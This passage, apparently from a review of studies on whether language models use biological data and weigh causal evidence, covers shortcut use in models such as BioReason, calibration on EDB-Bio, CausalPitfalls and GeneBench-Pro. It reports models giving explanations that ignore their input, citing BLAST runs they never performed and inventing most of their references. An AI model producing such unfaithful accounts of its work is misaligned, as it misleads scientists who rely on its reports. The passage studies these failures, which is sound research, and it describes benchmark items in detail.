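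| Prot2Text-V2, description of a protein | Falls by 0.177 when the protein's name is hidden | Sequence, 97.0% |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B, cell type | 0.446 → 0.351 | The cell's gene list, 93.7% |
| CellWhisperer, cell type | 0.98 → 0.53 in one of five datasets | The cell's measurements, 96.1% |

Four of the models clearly used their biological data, while BioReason and BioReason-Pro relied on text. BioReason-Pro's text contained a list of likely functions from another program, and the model's answers mostly agreed with that list.

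BioReason could get most answers right from the gene name, without using the DNA. Fang and colleagues made a table of the most common disease for each gene name in the training data, and looking up the name gives the correct answer to 93.2% of the test questions. The developers of BioReason and BioReason-Pro always included this kind of helpful text during training. Prot2Text-V2's developers hid the protein's name 80% of the time, and that model learned to use the sequence. Hiding the name is a plausible explanation for the difference between the models, but Fang and colleagues did not test it by retraining a model both ways.

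Another possibility is that the biological data reached the language model in a form that contained nothing useful. To check, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the same numbers that the language model receives. For BioReason, they used 165 questions in which the same text could be paired with different diseases. The probe got 73.5% right, compared with 70.8% for the best guess from the text. That lead of four or five questions is weak evidence that BioReason failed to use useful information. There is stronger evidence that BioReason-Pro did. On whether a protein binds DNA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.736 for the model itself.

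Higher accuracy did not necessarily mean that a model used its data more. Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.7%, but shuffling the DNA made almost no difference before or after this training. Across 42 versions of BioReason with different sizes and training settings, more accurate versions did not consistently depend more on the DNA. By contrast, Cell2Sentence-Scale's accuracy rose from 36.6% with 2 billion parameters to 44.6% with 27 billion, and the larger version also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the genes that distinguish one cell type from another.

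### Explanations that ignore the data

BioReason starts its reasoning trace by stating which DNA letter changed into which. After reinforcement learning, it gave the same change, T to C, in all 145 responses to a set of held-out questions, and it did so even when the researchers shuffled the DNA. This was correct for 7.2% of the substitutions, while random guessing among the twelve possible substitutions would get about 8%. This step therefore contains no information about the variant, even though the trace reads as though the model had examined it.

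BioReason-Pro's traces sometimes did not match its answers. In 53 conflict tests, part of the input text implied a function that the rest of the input did not support. This function appeared in the model's own wording in 23 of the traces but was missing from the final answers. In one case, the trace described a part of the protein that recognizes DNA, but the model's list of functions did not include DNA binding.

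Cell2Sentence-Scale doesn't normally give reasons for its answers, so the researchers prompted it to justify its choice of cell type for 2,000 cells. It cited more than 60 genes on average, and in every dataset most of them were for ribosomal proteins. Nearly all cells need these proteins, so the genes do little to identify a cell's type. The first five genes it cited were more relevant, but the full set was less relevant than a random draw from the cell's gene list. Asking for an explanation also lowered the model's accuracy from 45% to 41%.

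Fang and colleagues then tried to fix the first step of BioReason's explanation by training the model to name the altered DNA letters. It got 67.1% of them right on the held-out questions but only 12.2% when the DNA was random, so this step now depended on the DNA. However, shuffling the DNA lowered the accuracy of its disease predictions by only 2.1 percentage points. The training had made the first step more accurate without making the answer depend on it. Most of the gain in naming letters came from DNA that was in the training data. On new DNA, the model got 14.8% right, compared with 11.1% for always naming the most common change.

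These experiments cover six specialized models. The version of BioReason came from a later study because its original developers had not released theirs. General-purpose models such as GPT receive all their evidence as text, so they may behave differently. Kim and colleagues' comparison with and without candidate paths is a rough version of the same test. The paths made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, but many were irrelevant or misleading, so a good reasoner might also have gained little from them.

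### General and scientific models on molecular sequences

Specialized models often predict better than general ones, but they give worse explanations. In *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 general-purpose models with six that had scientific training. Their test, OmicsBench, has 1,160 questions about DNA, RNA and protein sequences. A model might have to decide whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter, the place where a cell starts to read a gene, and cite the evidence for its answer.

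The researchers use another language model to score the evidence in each response, with a measure they call Rubric Recall. Each question has about three categories of evidence, such as known sequence patterns or similarity to other genes. A response earns credit for a category if it mentions at least one item from the reference solution, such as a TATA box (a short pattern found in many promoters) at the right position.

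A scientific model had the best prediction score on each of the six tasks. The largest gap was in detecting epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that help to control genes. ChatNT scored 86.9 on this task, where guessing would score 0 and perfect prediction 100, while the best general-purpose model scored 21.0. But two of the six scientific models ranked below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average. The general-purpose models, by contrast, recovered more of the evidence, averaging 13.8% against 3.0% for the scientific models. ChatNT was close to zero, and the best model, Grok-4, recovered only 21.1%.

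Ying and colleagues suggest that the scientific models learned shortcuts from sequence to label. They may be right, but the low scores could also mean that these models write very little. Their responses averaged 47 tokens (word fragments), compared with 857 for the general-purpose models, and a response that gives only a label can't earn credit for evidence. Long answers that the researchers had stuffed with jargon still scored below 1.2%, so length alone isn't enough for a high score.

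The reference solutions are also biased. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them using databases and search tools, and the researchers discarded questions on which it reached the wrong answer. Three experts then reviewed the rest. The tested models had no tools, so they could hardly have reproduced some of the evidence in those solutions, which may partly explain why even the best scores were low.

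Both studies include ChatNT, and together they show why a missing explanation is poor evidence that a model took a shortcut. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the DNA, ChatNT's accuracy on splice sites fell from 98.8% to 50.2%, so it was clearly using the sequence. BioReason describes a DNA change in every response but barely uses the DNA to predict the disease. A user who judged the two models by their explanations would wrongly trust BioReason over ChatNT to use a DNA sequence.

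Prediction and explanation can improve together. Ying and colleagues trained a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, using answers and evidence from a tool-using agent. The model's Rubric Recall rose from 9.6% to 25.7%, and its promoter-detection score rose from 6.1 to 39.2, without tools at test time. Part of the gain in recall may reflect style, because the training evidence and the reference solutions came from the same kind of agent.

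The general-purpose models' longer explanations also contained fabrications. Experts who read a sample of responses found weak statistical hints treated as proof, and claims that a stretch of DNA was open to other molecules when nothing in the sequence could establish this. On protein questions, the responses often included results attributed to BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences. The models had no access to BLAST, so a BLAST search could not have produced their answers.

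## Do they weigh experimental evidence correctly?

Most of the tests so far gave the model little more than the names of genes and cells. A biologist judging a causal claim usually also has results from related experiments, and must decide how much weight to give each one. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. Their test, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training cases and 6,000 test cases, all built from published measurements.

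### One case from EDB-Bio

Does the cancer drug encorafenib raise the activity of the gene LINC00342 in SNU-1, a line of stomach cancer cells? The model receives six results from other experiments:

- In a line of lung cells, encorafenib lowered the gene's activity by 28%.
- In a line of skin cells, it raised the gene's activity by 45%.
- In SNU-1 itself, a different drug had no significant effect on the gene.
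- The other three results come from unrelated drugs in other cell lines.

Each result comes with details such as the number of cells, the standard error, the drug's target and the cell line's mutations. The model must then state the probability that an experiment with encorafenib in SNU-1 would support the claim. The researchers already have the result of this experiment but leave it out of the evidence. The claim counts as supported if the gene's expression rose by at least 41% (0.5 on a log2 scale) with an adjusted p-value below 0.05, as it did here.

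The two most relevant results are about equally strong but support opposite conclusions, so a sensible forecaster would barely change their initial estimate. It therefore takes more than one case to show whether a forecast was good, though thousands are enough.

### Drugs, gene knockouts and inherited variants

The cases come from three public collections. In each one, exactly or almost exactly half of the test claims are supported.

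| Source | Claim | When it counts as supported |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M, drug experiments on cancer cell lines | Drug D raises (or lowers) gene G in cell line C | Significant change of more than 0.5 in that direction |
| DepMap, CRISPR screens of cancer cell lines | Cell line C needs gene G to grow | Growth score of −0.5 or lower, and at least a 50% probability of dependency |
| GWAS Catalog, studies of human DNA variants | Variant S raises (or lowers) trait T | p below 5 × 10⁻⁸, effect in that direction |

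In a DepMap screen, researchers knock out one gene per cell, let the culture grow for about three weeks and see which cells have disappeared. In one test case, the model must judge whether the mesothelioma line MERO25 needs the gene DIS3L. The evidence includes two other mesothelioma lines, where knocking out DIS3L gave growth scores of −0.25 and −0.45. Both scores are on the harmless side of the threshold, though −0.45 is close to it, and the screen of MERO25 did not support the claim that it needs the gene.

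The drug and knockout claims are causal because someone intervened on the cells. The genetic claims are only associations, because they come from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which compare the DNA and traits of many people without changing anyone's DNA. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that has no effect on a trait can be associated with it because it lies near one that does. Success on the genetic claims therefore shows skill at predicting associations, the lowest of Pearl's three levels.

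### Good rankings, poor probabilities

In July 2026, the team tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Drugs | Knockouts | Genetics | Mean Brier | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.363 | 0.286 | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.661 |
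| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.752 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ranked the claims fairly well, placing a supported claim above an unsupported one about three times in four. But their mean Brier scores were worse than if they had answered 0.5 every time. The only clear exception was Opus 5 on genetics.

The rankings may also be a little less impressive than they look, because the researchers balanced the drug claims within each cell line but not within each gene. Information about which genes respond often could therefore raise the AUROC, as it did on PerturbQA.

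Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that their stated probabilities of support were too low. The word often means instead that someone's probabilities are too close to 0.5. A model that gives a probability of 0.05 to claims of which 30% turn out to be supported is underconfident in the researchers' sense, but it is too sure that the effects are absent. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were 26 percentage points away from how often such claims were supported, and Opus 5's were 24 points away.

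A likely reason is that the models started with a low probability for any effect, in line with how rare effects are in real experiments. Only about 9% of the measurements in Tahoe-100M show a significant change, and about 10% of the pairs in DepMap are dependencies. The standard prompt did not include the fact that half of the test claims were supported. Suppose the evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by ten. A forecaster who starts at 9% should end at about 50%, while one who starts at 50% should end at 91%. Both have weighed the evidence correctly, but the first will do badly on a test where half the claims are supported.

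The differences between the three sources fit this explanation. The GWAS Catalog consists almost entirely of positive findings, and Opus 5's probabilities were off by only 8 points on it, compared with 33 points on the drug claims. A laboratory that tests many unlikely hypotheses might therefore find the models' low probabilities more accurate than the Brier scores suggest. But this explanation can't fully account for the results, because when the researchers told the models to start from 0.5, calibration improved only modestly and the rankings got worse.

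Platt scaling, a statistical correction with two adjustable numbers, worked much better. One number stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and the other shifts them all up or down. The team fitted the correction to each model's probabilities for half of the cases from each source, then applied it to the other half. Mean Brier scores fell to 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.200 for Opus 5, while the rankings stayed practically the same. So the models' answers contained useful information, but their stated probabilities were poorly calibrated. A laboratory needs enough past results from the same kind of experiment to make this correction, so it can't use it for a new kind.

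### How much should one result count?

A probability after sixteen results doesn't reveal how a model used each of them. To find out, the team added the results one at a time, asked for a new probability after each, and calculated the *weight of evidence*. This is the change in the odds, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

The unit for the weight of a result is the deciban (dB), which I. J. Good and Alan Turing introduced. The weight is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the result multiplies the odds. For example, if a model raises its probability for a claim from 0.50 to 0.86 after reading a result, the odds rise from 1 to about 6.1, so the result had a weight of about 8 dB.

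To check whether updates of this size are justified, the researchers compared cases that started from similar probabilities. If the model's updates are the right size, the odds that a claim is supported should be 8 dB higher after an 8 dB update than after almost no update. The researchers summarized the comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large.

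For Qwen3 without reasoning, the slope was 0.13. When the model updated by 8 dB, from 0.50 to 0.86, the evidence justified a change of only about 1 dB, to 0.56. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also overreacted, but less. The slopes somewhat exaggerate the problem for models that write their probabilities as text. Such a model can give two different numbers when asked the same question twice, and this random variation looks like an unjustified update.

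A model can overreact to evidence and still end with a probability that is too low. Suppose it starts at 0.05 when it should start at 0.50, then treats a result worth 1 dB as worth 8 dB. It ends at 0.25, while the right answer is 0.56.

The experimental evidence helped overall, unlike the published passages that lowered Gemma's scores on gene pairs. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result and lowered it after a contrary one. But the total effect was small for the most capable models. Sixteen results moved Opus 5 towards the truth by an average of 1.4 dB, equivalent to a change in probability from 0.50 to 0.58. A small effect was partly to be expected, since many of the results were unrelated or inconclusive by design.

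On the knockout claims, the gains of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Yet both models ranked these claims more accurately than the other claims, with AUROCs of about 0.80. That accuracy may have come mostly from prior knowledge of the genes and cell lines, and only a little from the experiments they were shown.

### Order and relevance

The order in which results are presented shouldn't affect how a model weighs them. To test this, the researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral ones. Qwen3 without reasoning gave the strong result 0.69 dB more weight when it came first. Opus 5 gave it 0.27 dB less, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear order effect. These effects are small. At even odds, 0.27 dB changes a probability by less than two percentage points, so order is a minor concern for users of the two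 commercial models.

Another test paired a supporting result with an invented result in which the same experiment had the opposite outcome. The researchers expected the weight of the pair to equal the sum of the two separate weights. GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.26 dB of this sum, Opus 5 came within 1.55 dB, and Qwen3 without reasoning was off by 7.54 dB. Adding the weights is correct only if the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. A careful biologist who saw the same experiment give opposite outcomes might suspect a fault and discount both, so a moderate departure from the sum isn't necessarily a mistake.

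The hardest part of weighing evidence is deciding which results are relevant. Bioinformaticians with doctorates ranked the types of evidence for each kind of claim. For drug claims, their order was:

1. the same drug in another cell line
2. a drug with the same mechanism
3. a different drug in the same cell line
4. a summary of the drug's effects across the genome
5. an unrelated experiment

Compared with this ranking, all the models gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also gave too much weight to the genome-wide summary, which provides little information about any one gene. On the genetic claims, all the models gave more weight to the same variant's links with other traits than to other variants in the same gene that affect the trait in question.

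Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking itself is open to doubt. One case concerned belumosudil, a drug that blocks the enzymes ROCK1 and ROCK2. The evidence included a result for the malaria drug artesunate, which was labelled as sharing belumosudil's mechanism. The two drugs share only the broad category "inhibitor/antagonist", and the data list artesunate as acting on a different pathway. If many labels are this loose, the models were right to discount that type of evidence.

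### Training on a proper scoring rule

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 to give better probabilities, using its Brier score as the reward. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a claim has a true probability q of being supported and the model states p, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

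The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. If a claim's true probability is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a model that states 0.7 and 0.30 for one that states 1. Rewarding only right answers would not separate the two, because a lucky guess stated with certainty would score as well as a careful estimate.

The trained models, called Ibis0, come in three versions. One gives a probability immediately, and another writes out its reasoning first. For the third, the classifier, the researchers replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that produces a single number, and trained it with a different proper scoring rule. The table's last column gives the average gap between the models' probabilities and how often claims given those probabilities were supported.

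| | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning (before training) | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

All three did better than a constant forecast on every type of claim. The classifier had the best Brier score and the best ranking of any model in the study. However, much of its lead over Opus 5 came from how the probabilities were scaled, since applying the statistical correction to both reduces the difference between their Brier scores from 0.100 to 0.029. Writing out the reasoning made the trained model slightly worse.

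Models that made good final forecasts also did not always update sensibly. The classifier's slope was only 0.41, while the version that answers immediately had a slope of 0.89, close to the ideal. The classifier was the most sensitive to order, giving a result about 1 dB more weight when it came first.

Some of what the classifier learned about drugs may have little to do with biology. The researchers trained a standard statistical method using only the numbers in the drug evidence, with no text and no names of genes, drugs or cell lines. Its Brier score was 0.221, compared with 0.206 for the classifier, so it achieved about two-thirds of the classifier's improvement over a constant forecast. On the same claims, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.219 and Opus 5 scored 0.223 even after the statistical correction, which is about the same as the numbers-only method.

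The benefits of training also carried over only partly from one kind of biology to another. When the team trained the classifier on two of the sources and tested it on the third, it kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Its Brier scores were 0.254 on drugs, 0.234 on knockouts and 0.299 on genetics, so only the knockout score was better than that of a constant forecast. The calibration may have carried over only because the classifier learned that half of the claims are supported, which is true of all three sources but seldom true in a laboratory.

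The genetics scores also need caution because a result withheld in one test case could appear as evidence in a training case. This happened for 53% of the genetic test claims. When the researchers recalculated the scores without the overlapping cases from all three sources, the trained models' mean Brier scores changed by at most 0.005. This is reassuring, but the recalculation didn't remove variants that people inherit together with the one in the question and that carry nearly the same information. Before seeing any evidence, the classifier gave the correct outcome on genetic claims an average probability of 0.73.

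### Choosing the next experiment

Good probabilities could help a laboratory decide what to test next. The most useful experiment is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. If a claim has probability p of being true, we can measure the uncertainty about it in bits as H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

For example, if a claim currently has a probability of 0.5, its uncertainty is 1 bit. A proposed experiment has a 40% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability to 0.8, and a 60% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to 0.3. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.72 bits after a positive result and 0.88 bits after a negative one. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.82 bits, so the experiment would reduce uncertainty by about 0.18 bits on average.

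Igoe and colleagues gave each method 16 possible experiments with hidden results. Their method used Ibis0 to supply the probabilities and a second trained model to write one plausible positive and one plausible negative result for each experiment, then chose the experiment with the highest expected value. Its first choice removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. When the team asked language models directly to pick an experiment, no model's choice removed more than 0.062 bits. Starting from a probability of 0.50, removing 0.155 bits is like moving to 0.73, and removing 0.062 bits is like moving to 0.65.

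This comparison favors the new method because the researchers measured uncertainty with the Ibis0 classifier, which had also chosen the experiments. The method therefore chose experiments to maximize the same quantity it was graded on. In a fairer test, the researchers also measured how much probability the classifier gave to the correct outcome as results came in. On that measure, their method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random selection but did only slightly better than Opus 5.

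The gain also depended on the explicit calculation. When the team asked Ibis0 to pick an experiment directly, it did no better than the other models. The comparison doesn't include the same calculation with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. With the statistical correction, those two models might close much of the gap.

The researchers all work at Edison Scientific, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The company sells an AI scientist called Kosmos and has announced an agreement to use it across Pfizer's research and development. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* reports a similar agreement with Incyte, which hopes to use AI to guide the design of experiments. A finding that specially trained models choose experiments better than general-purpose ones suits such a company. But the team released the data, the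 trained models and every forecast, so competitors can check the results.

EDB-Bio covers only part of what scientists mean by weighing evidence. The model receives tidy summaries of results, and almost every summary of a given type comes from the same kind of study. EDB-Bio doesn't test whether the model can detect that a paper lacks a control group or draws conclusions that go beyond its data.

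### Medical claims and invented papers

Users often ask a model to find the evidence as well as judge it. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 causal claims, such as that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The claims came from an analysis of diagnosis codes for people with diabetes who repeatedly visited emergency rooms. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported and 6 unsupported. For each claim, the models had to say whether the scientific literature supports it and, if so, cite the three strongest papers, with a link, the abstract and a quotation from each.

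The models' answers matched the clinicians' on 9 to 14 of the 17 claims. Answering "yes" every time would have matched on 11. Most models accepted all 11 supported claims, but no model rejected more than 3 of the 6 unsupported ones, and several rejected only one. A user who suspects that one condition causes another would therefore learn little from a "yes".

This is the opposite of the bias in EDB-Bio, where models gave supported claims too little credit. The two studies used different models, but they also asked different questions. The EDB-Bio questions are about one measurement with a strict threshold, and most such measurements show no effect. The medical prompt is about whether supporting evidence exists, and most plausible links between common diseases have some published paper supporting them. A language model's tendency to say yes or no apparently depends on the question as well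 as the model, so a correction that works for one task could make answers worse on another.

The models' citations were much worse than their conclusions, and even correct conclusions often came with citations to papers that don't exist. Only 103 of the 369 papers the models cited are real. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, while none of Mistral's 46 were real. The researchers judged that 67 of the 103 real papers supported the claim, but the models supplied a genuine supporting quotation for only 9.

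Ahmed and colleagues call their study preliminary. The test has only 6 unsupported claims, so one more correct answer raises a model's rejection rate by 17 percentage points. The answer key is based on the opinions of four clinicians, not the results of interventions. The models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are from older generations, and some may have been unable to search the literature when they answered.

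Newer models invent fewer references but still invent many. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could supply the missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages, which were not specifically about causes. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses were fabrications, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses but got every detail right in only 54.6%. GPT-5.5 got every detail right in 48.1%.

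An invented reference is hard to spot by reading because it looks real and fits the surrounding text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) mentions audits of conference papers that found invented references several expert reviewers had missed. Looking up the title takes a minute and catches most of these. It takes longer to check that a real paper supports the causal claim. In the medical study, seven of the real papers reported only an association.

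## Can they find a causal effect in raw data?

The models in EDB-Bio received tidy summaries of experiments. Biologists often have to estimate a causal effect from raw files that come from a sequencing machine or a hospital. Knowing biology helps them decide which factors might matter, but it doesn't reveal what is wrong with a particular dataset. Confounders, selection bias and mislabelled samples can all make the estimate wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

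Suppose doctors give a drug to 80 young patients and 20 old ones, while 20 young patients and 80 old ones don't get it. Among the young, 80% recover with the drug and 90% without it. Among the old, 30% recover with it and 40% without. The drug lowers recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups. But 70% of all treated patients recover, compared with 50% of the untreated, because most of the treated patients are young. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

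The way people are selected into a dataset can create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose two unrelated diseases, A and B, each affect 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone with either disease and no one else. In the hospital, 10% of the patients with A also have B, but every patient without A has B, since otherwise they wouldn't be there. An analyst with only hospital records could conclude that A protects against B, a mistake known as Berkson's paradox.

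Mislabelling usually makes effects harder to detect. If a fifth of the samples in each group really belong to the other group, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of its true size. An analyst who thinks to check can sometimes find the error from the biology. For example, a sample labelled male shouldn't express XIST, a gene that is normally active only in cells with two X chromosomes.

### CausalPitfalls

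Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built a test called CausalPitfalls to see whether language models avoid such mistakes. It covers 15 problems in six categories, with 75 questions and 75 datasets of more than 500 samples each. The researchers simulated the data, so they know the true effects. Each model was tested once answering directly from the raw data alone and once in a version where it could write and run code first.

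The table shows the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten models, as a percentage of the available points.

| Category | Example | Direct | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding and selection | Simpson's paradox | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| Interventions | Telling experiments from passive observation | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| Counterfactuals | What would have happened without treatment | 18.6 | 17.0 |
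| Mediation | Effects that pass through another variable | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Causal discovery | Which variable is the cause | 37.0 | 26.7 |
| Generalization | Applying a result to another population | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| Average | | 40.7 | 43.0 |

Each problem has a scoring guide, which GPT-4o used to assign points. For Simpson's paradox, a model gets full points if it identifies the confounder, describes the effect within each group and explains that the overall comparison is misleading. An answer that uses only the overall comparison gets no points. When three doctoral students in statistics scored 150 of the same answers, their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum. That is a sizeable error for a single answer, though some of it should cancel out in the averages.

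Letting models run code raised the average score across all ten only from 23.2 to 25.2. GPT-4.1 gained the most, from 25.2 to 37.3, while Mistral 7B fell from 14.4 to 7.7 because its code often failed. When models whose code often failed had one chance to fix it, they scored about as well as they had without running code. o4-mini did worse with code in three of the six categories, although Du and colleagues describe substantial gains in every category.

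Hints mattered more. Each question comes in five versions. The easiest names the confounder and includes an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. From the easiest version to the hardest, o4-mini's score fell from 56.7 to 32.8 with code and from 60.7 to 17.8 without it, so code helped most when the question gave no hints.

Prior knowledge can also override the data. The researchers simulated a drink that was either good or bad for health, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but always answered "beneficial", so all three models were right in two of the four cases. A model could make the same mistake with a famous cancer gene that is irrelevant in a biologist's data.

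All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The direct version is also an unnatural test, because no statistician would estimate an adjusted effect by reading hundreds of rows.

### GeneBench-Pro

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which OpenAI published in June 2026, tested newer models on much longer analyses. Its 129 problems come mainly from genetics, with others on cancer, proteins and drug response. The model receives messy data files and a short prompt that defines the quantity to estimate but not the method. It works as an agent, taking many steps, and can run Python and R but has no internet access. Each problem has 3 to 13 points (median 6) where a plausible wrong choice leads to a different answer.

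In one problem, a person has tested negative for being a carrier of a recessive disease, and the agent must estimate the risk that the person and a partner will conceive an affected child. The agent has to distinguish real gene deletions from signals that resemble them, and use control samples to estimate how often the test misses a carrier. It must also estimate how common carriers are among all potential partners, although only a selected group of them took the test. The correct probability that the person is a carrier despite the negative result is 3.96%. The risk is 0.28%, which is this probability multiplied by the partners' carrier frequency of about 28% and by the 1/4 chance that a child of two carriers inherits the disease.

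Li and Ho simulated all the data from a known causal structure because real data often allow several defensible analyses, and an answer key based on one of them penalizes the others. If an analysis involves six choices, and a flawless analyst matches the key 90% of the time at each, that analyst will pass only 53% of the time. With simulated data, the developers could try plausible wrong analyses and check that they gave clearly different answers. They also based each answer key on the result the right method gives when applied to the files, because random variation can make that result differ from the number used to generate the data.

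A script grades the agent's answers. The agent passes only if every number it was asked for falls within a fixed tolerance, with no partial credit. The prompt falsely states that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of the agent's reasoning will affect its grade.

Eleven outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems and found mistakes. For example, one answer key was described as using a standard method for estimating genetic correlation but used a different one. The developers then corrected it. If faulty answer keys explained most of the failures, models should do worse on the other 47 problems, which had no outside review. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them, passing 34.1% compared with 25.7% of the reviewed problems. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the developers did not choose the reviewed problems at random.

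The table shows each model at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro mode | 31.5% | 24.3–38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 22.5–35.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3% | 17.8–29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.5% | 11.6–21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 11.0–21.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.2–16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 6.0–12.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 5.1–11.6% |
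| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 2.7–7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 1.6–5.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.6% | 0.1–1.4% |

These are averages over repeated attempts, ten for most models and five for Claude and the Pro mode. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts on 46% of the problems and succeeded in at least half of its attempts on another 30%. Its low overall pass rate is compatible with fairly good individual decisions. A model that makes six independent decisions, each with an 81% chance of being right, will get all six right 28% of the time.

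GPT-5.6 Sol passed 3.7% of the time on GeneBench-Pro with reasoning switched off and 28.7% at the highest setting. By contrast, written reasoning did little for Gemma on gene pairs and slightly hurt Ibis0 on experimental evidence. This is probably because the answer to a GeneBench-Pro problem can be worked out from the files, whereas reasoning can't supply a missing fact about a cell.

The pass rates don't show how often a model would get an ordinary analysis right, because Li and Ho deliberately made the problems hard and revised them after trial runs with frontier models. They report no pass rate for human experts, but they estimate that an expert working alone would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical problem.

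### A drug that affects who gets treated

In one GeneBench-Pro problem, the model must work out how a drug affects the time until an event, such as death, in patients with different genotypes. The files include repeated measurements of a biomarker, a substance in the body that tracks the disease. The problem is difficult because the drug changes the biomarker, which then influences whether a patient gets the drug.

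An invented example shows why this matters. Half of 2,000 patients, chosen at random, take the drug at first. Three months later, the biomarker is high in 80% of the untreated patients and 40% of the treated ones. Doctors then decide again who takes the drug, giving it to 75% of patients with a high biomarker and 25% of those with a low one. Over the next year, the risk of death without the drug is 40% for patients with a high biomarker and 20% for the rest. Taking the drug during that year lowers either risk by 10 percentage points.

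If nobody took the drug, 36% would die (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%). If everyone took it in both periods, 18% would die (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%). The true effect is therefore a reduction of 18 percentage points. An analyst trying to estimate this effect can compare the patients who took the drug in both periods with those who never took it.

| | Always treated | Never treated |
|---|---|---|
| High biomarker, patients (deaths) | 300 (90) | 200 (80) |
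| Low biomarker, patients (deaths) | 150 (15) | 150 (30) |
| Risk of death | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| High biomarker after weighting | 400 (120) | 800 (320) |
| Low biomarker after weighting | 600 (60) | 200 (40) |
| Risk of death after weighting | 18% | 36% |

Before weighting, the drug appears to reduce deaths by only 8 points, because doctors were more likely to continue treating the sicker patients. The usual remedy, comparing patients with the same biomarker level, gives a reduction of 10 points at both levels. This is still too small because it excludes the lives the drug saved by lowering the biomarker in the first three months. Ignoring the biomarker and adjusting for it in the usual way therefore both give the wrong answer, a problem statisticians call treatment-confounder feedback.

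Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this problem. Each patient counts as 1/p patients, where p is the probability that someone with the same biomarker level would receive the same treatment. For example, a patient with a low biomarker who got the drug in the second period had a 25% chance of getting it, and so counts as four patients. The weighted groups look as they would if the biomarker had not influenced the doctors' second decision. Their risks are 18% and 36%, which gives the true effect.

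Researchers usually analyse survival with a Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁A(t) + β₂X)

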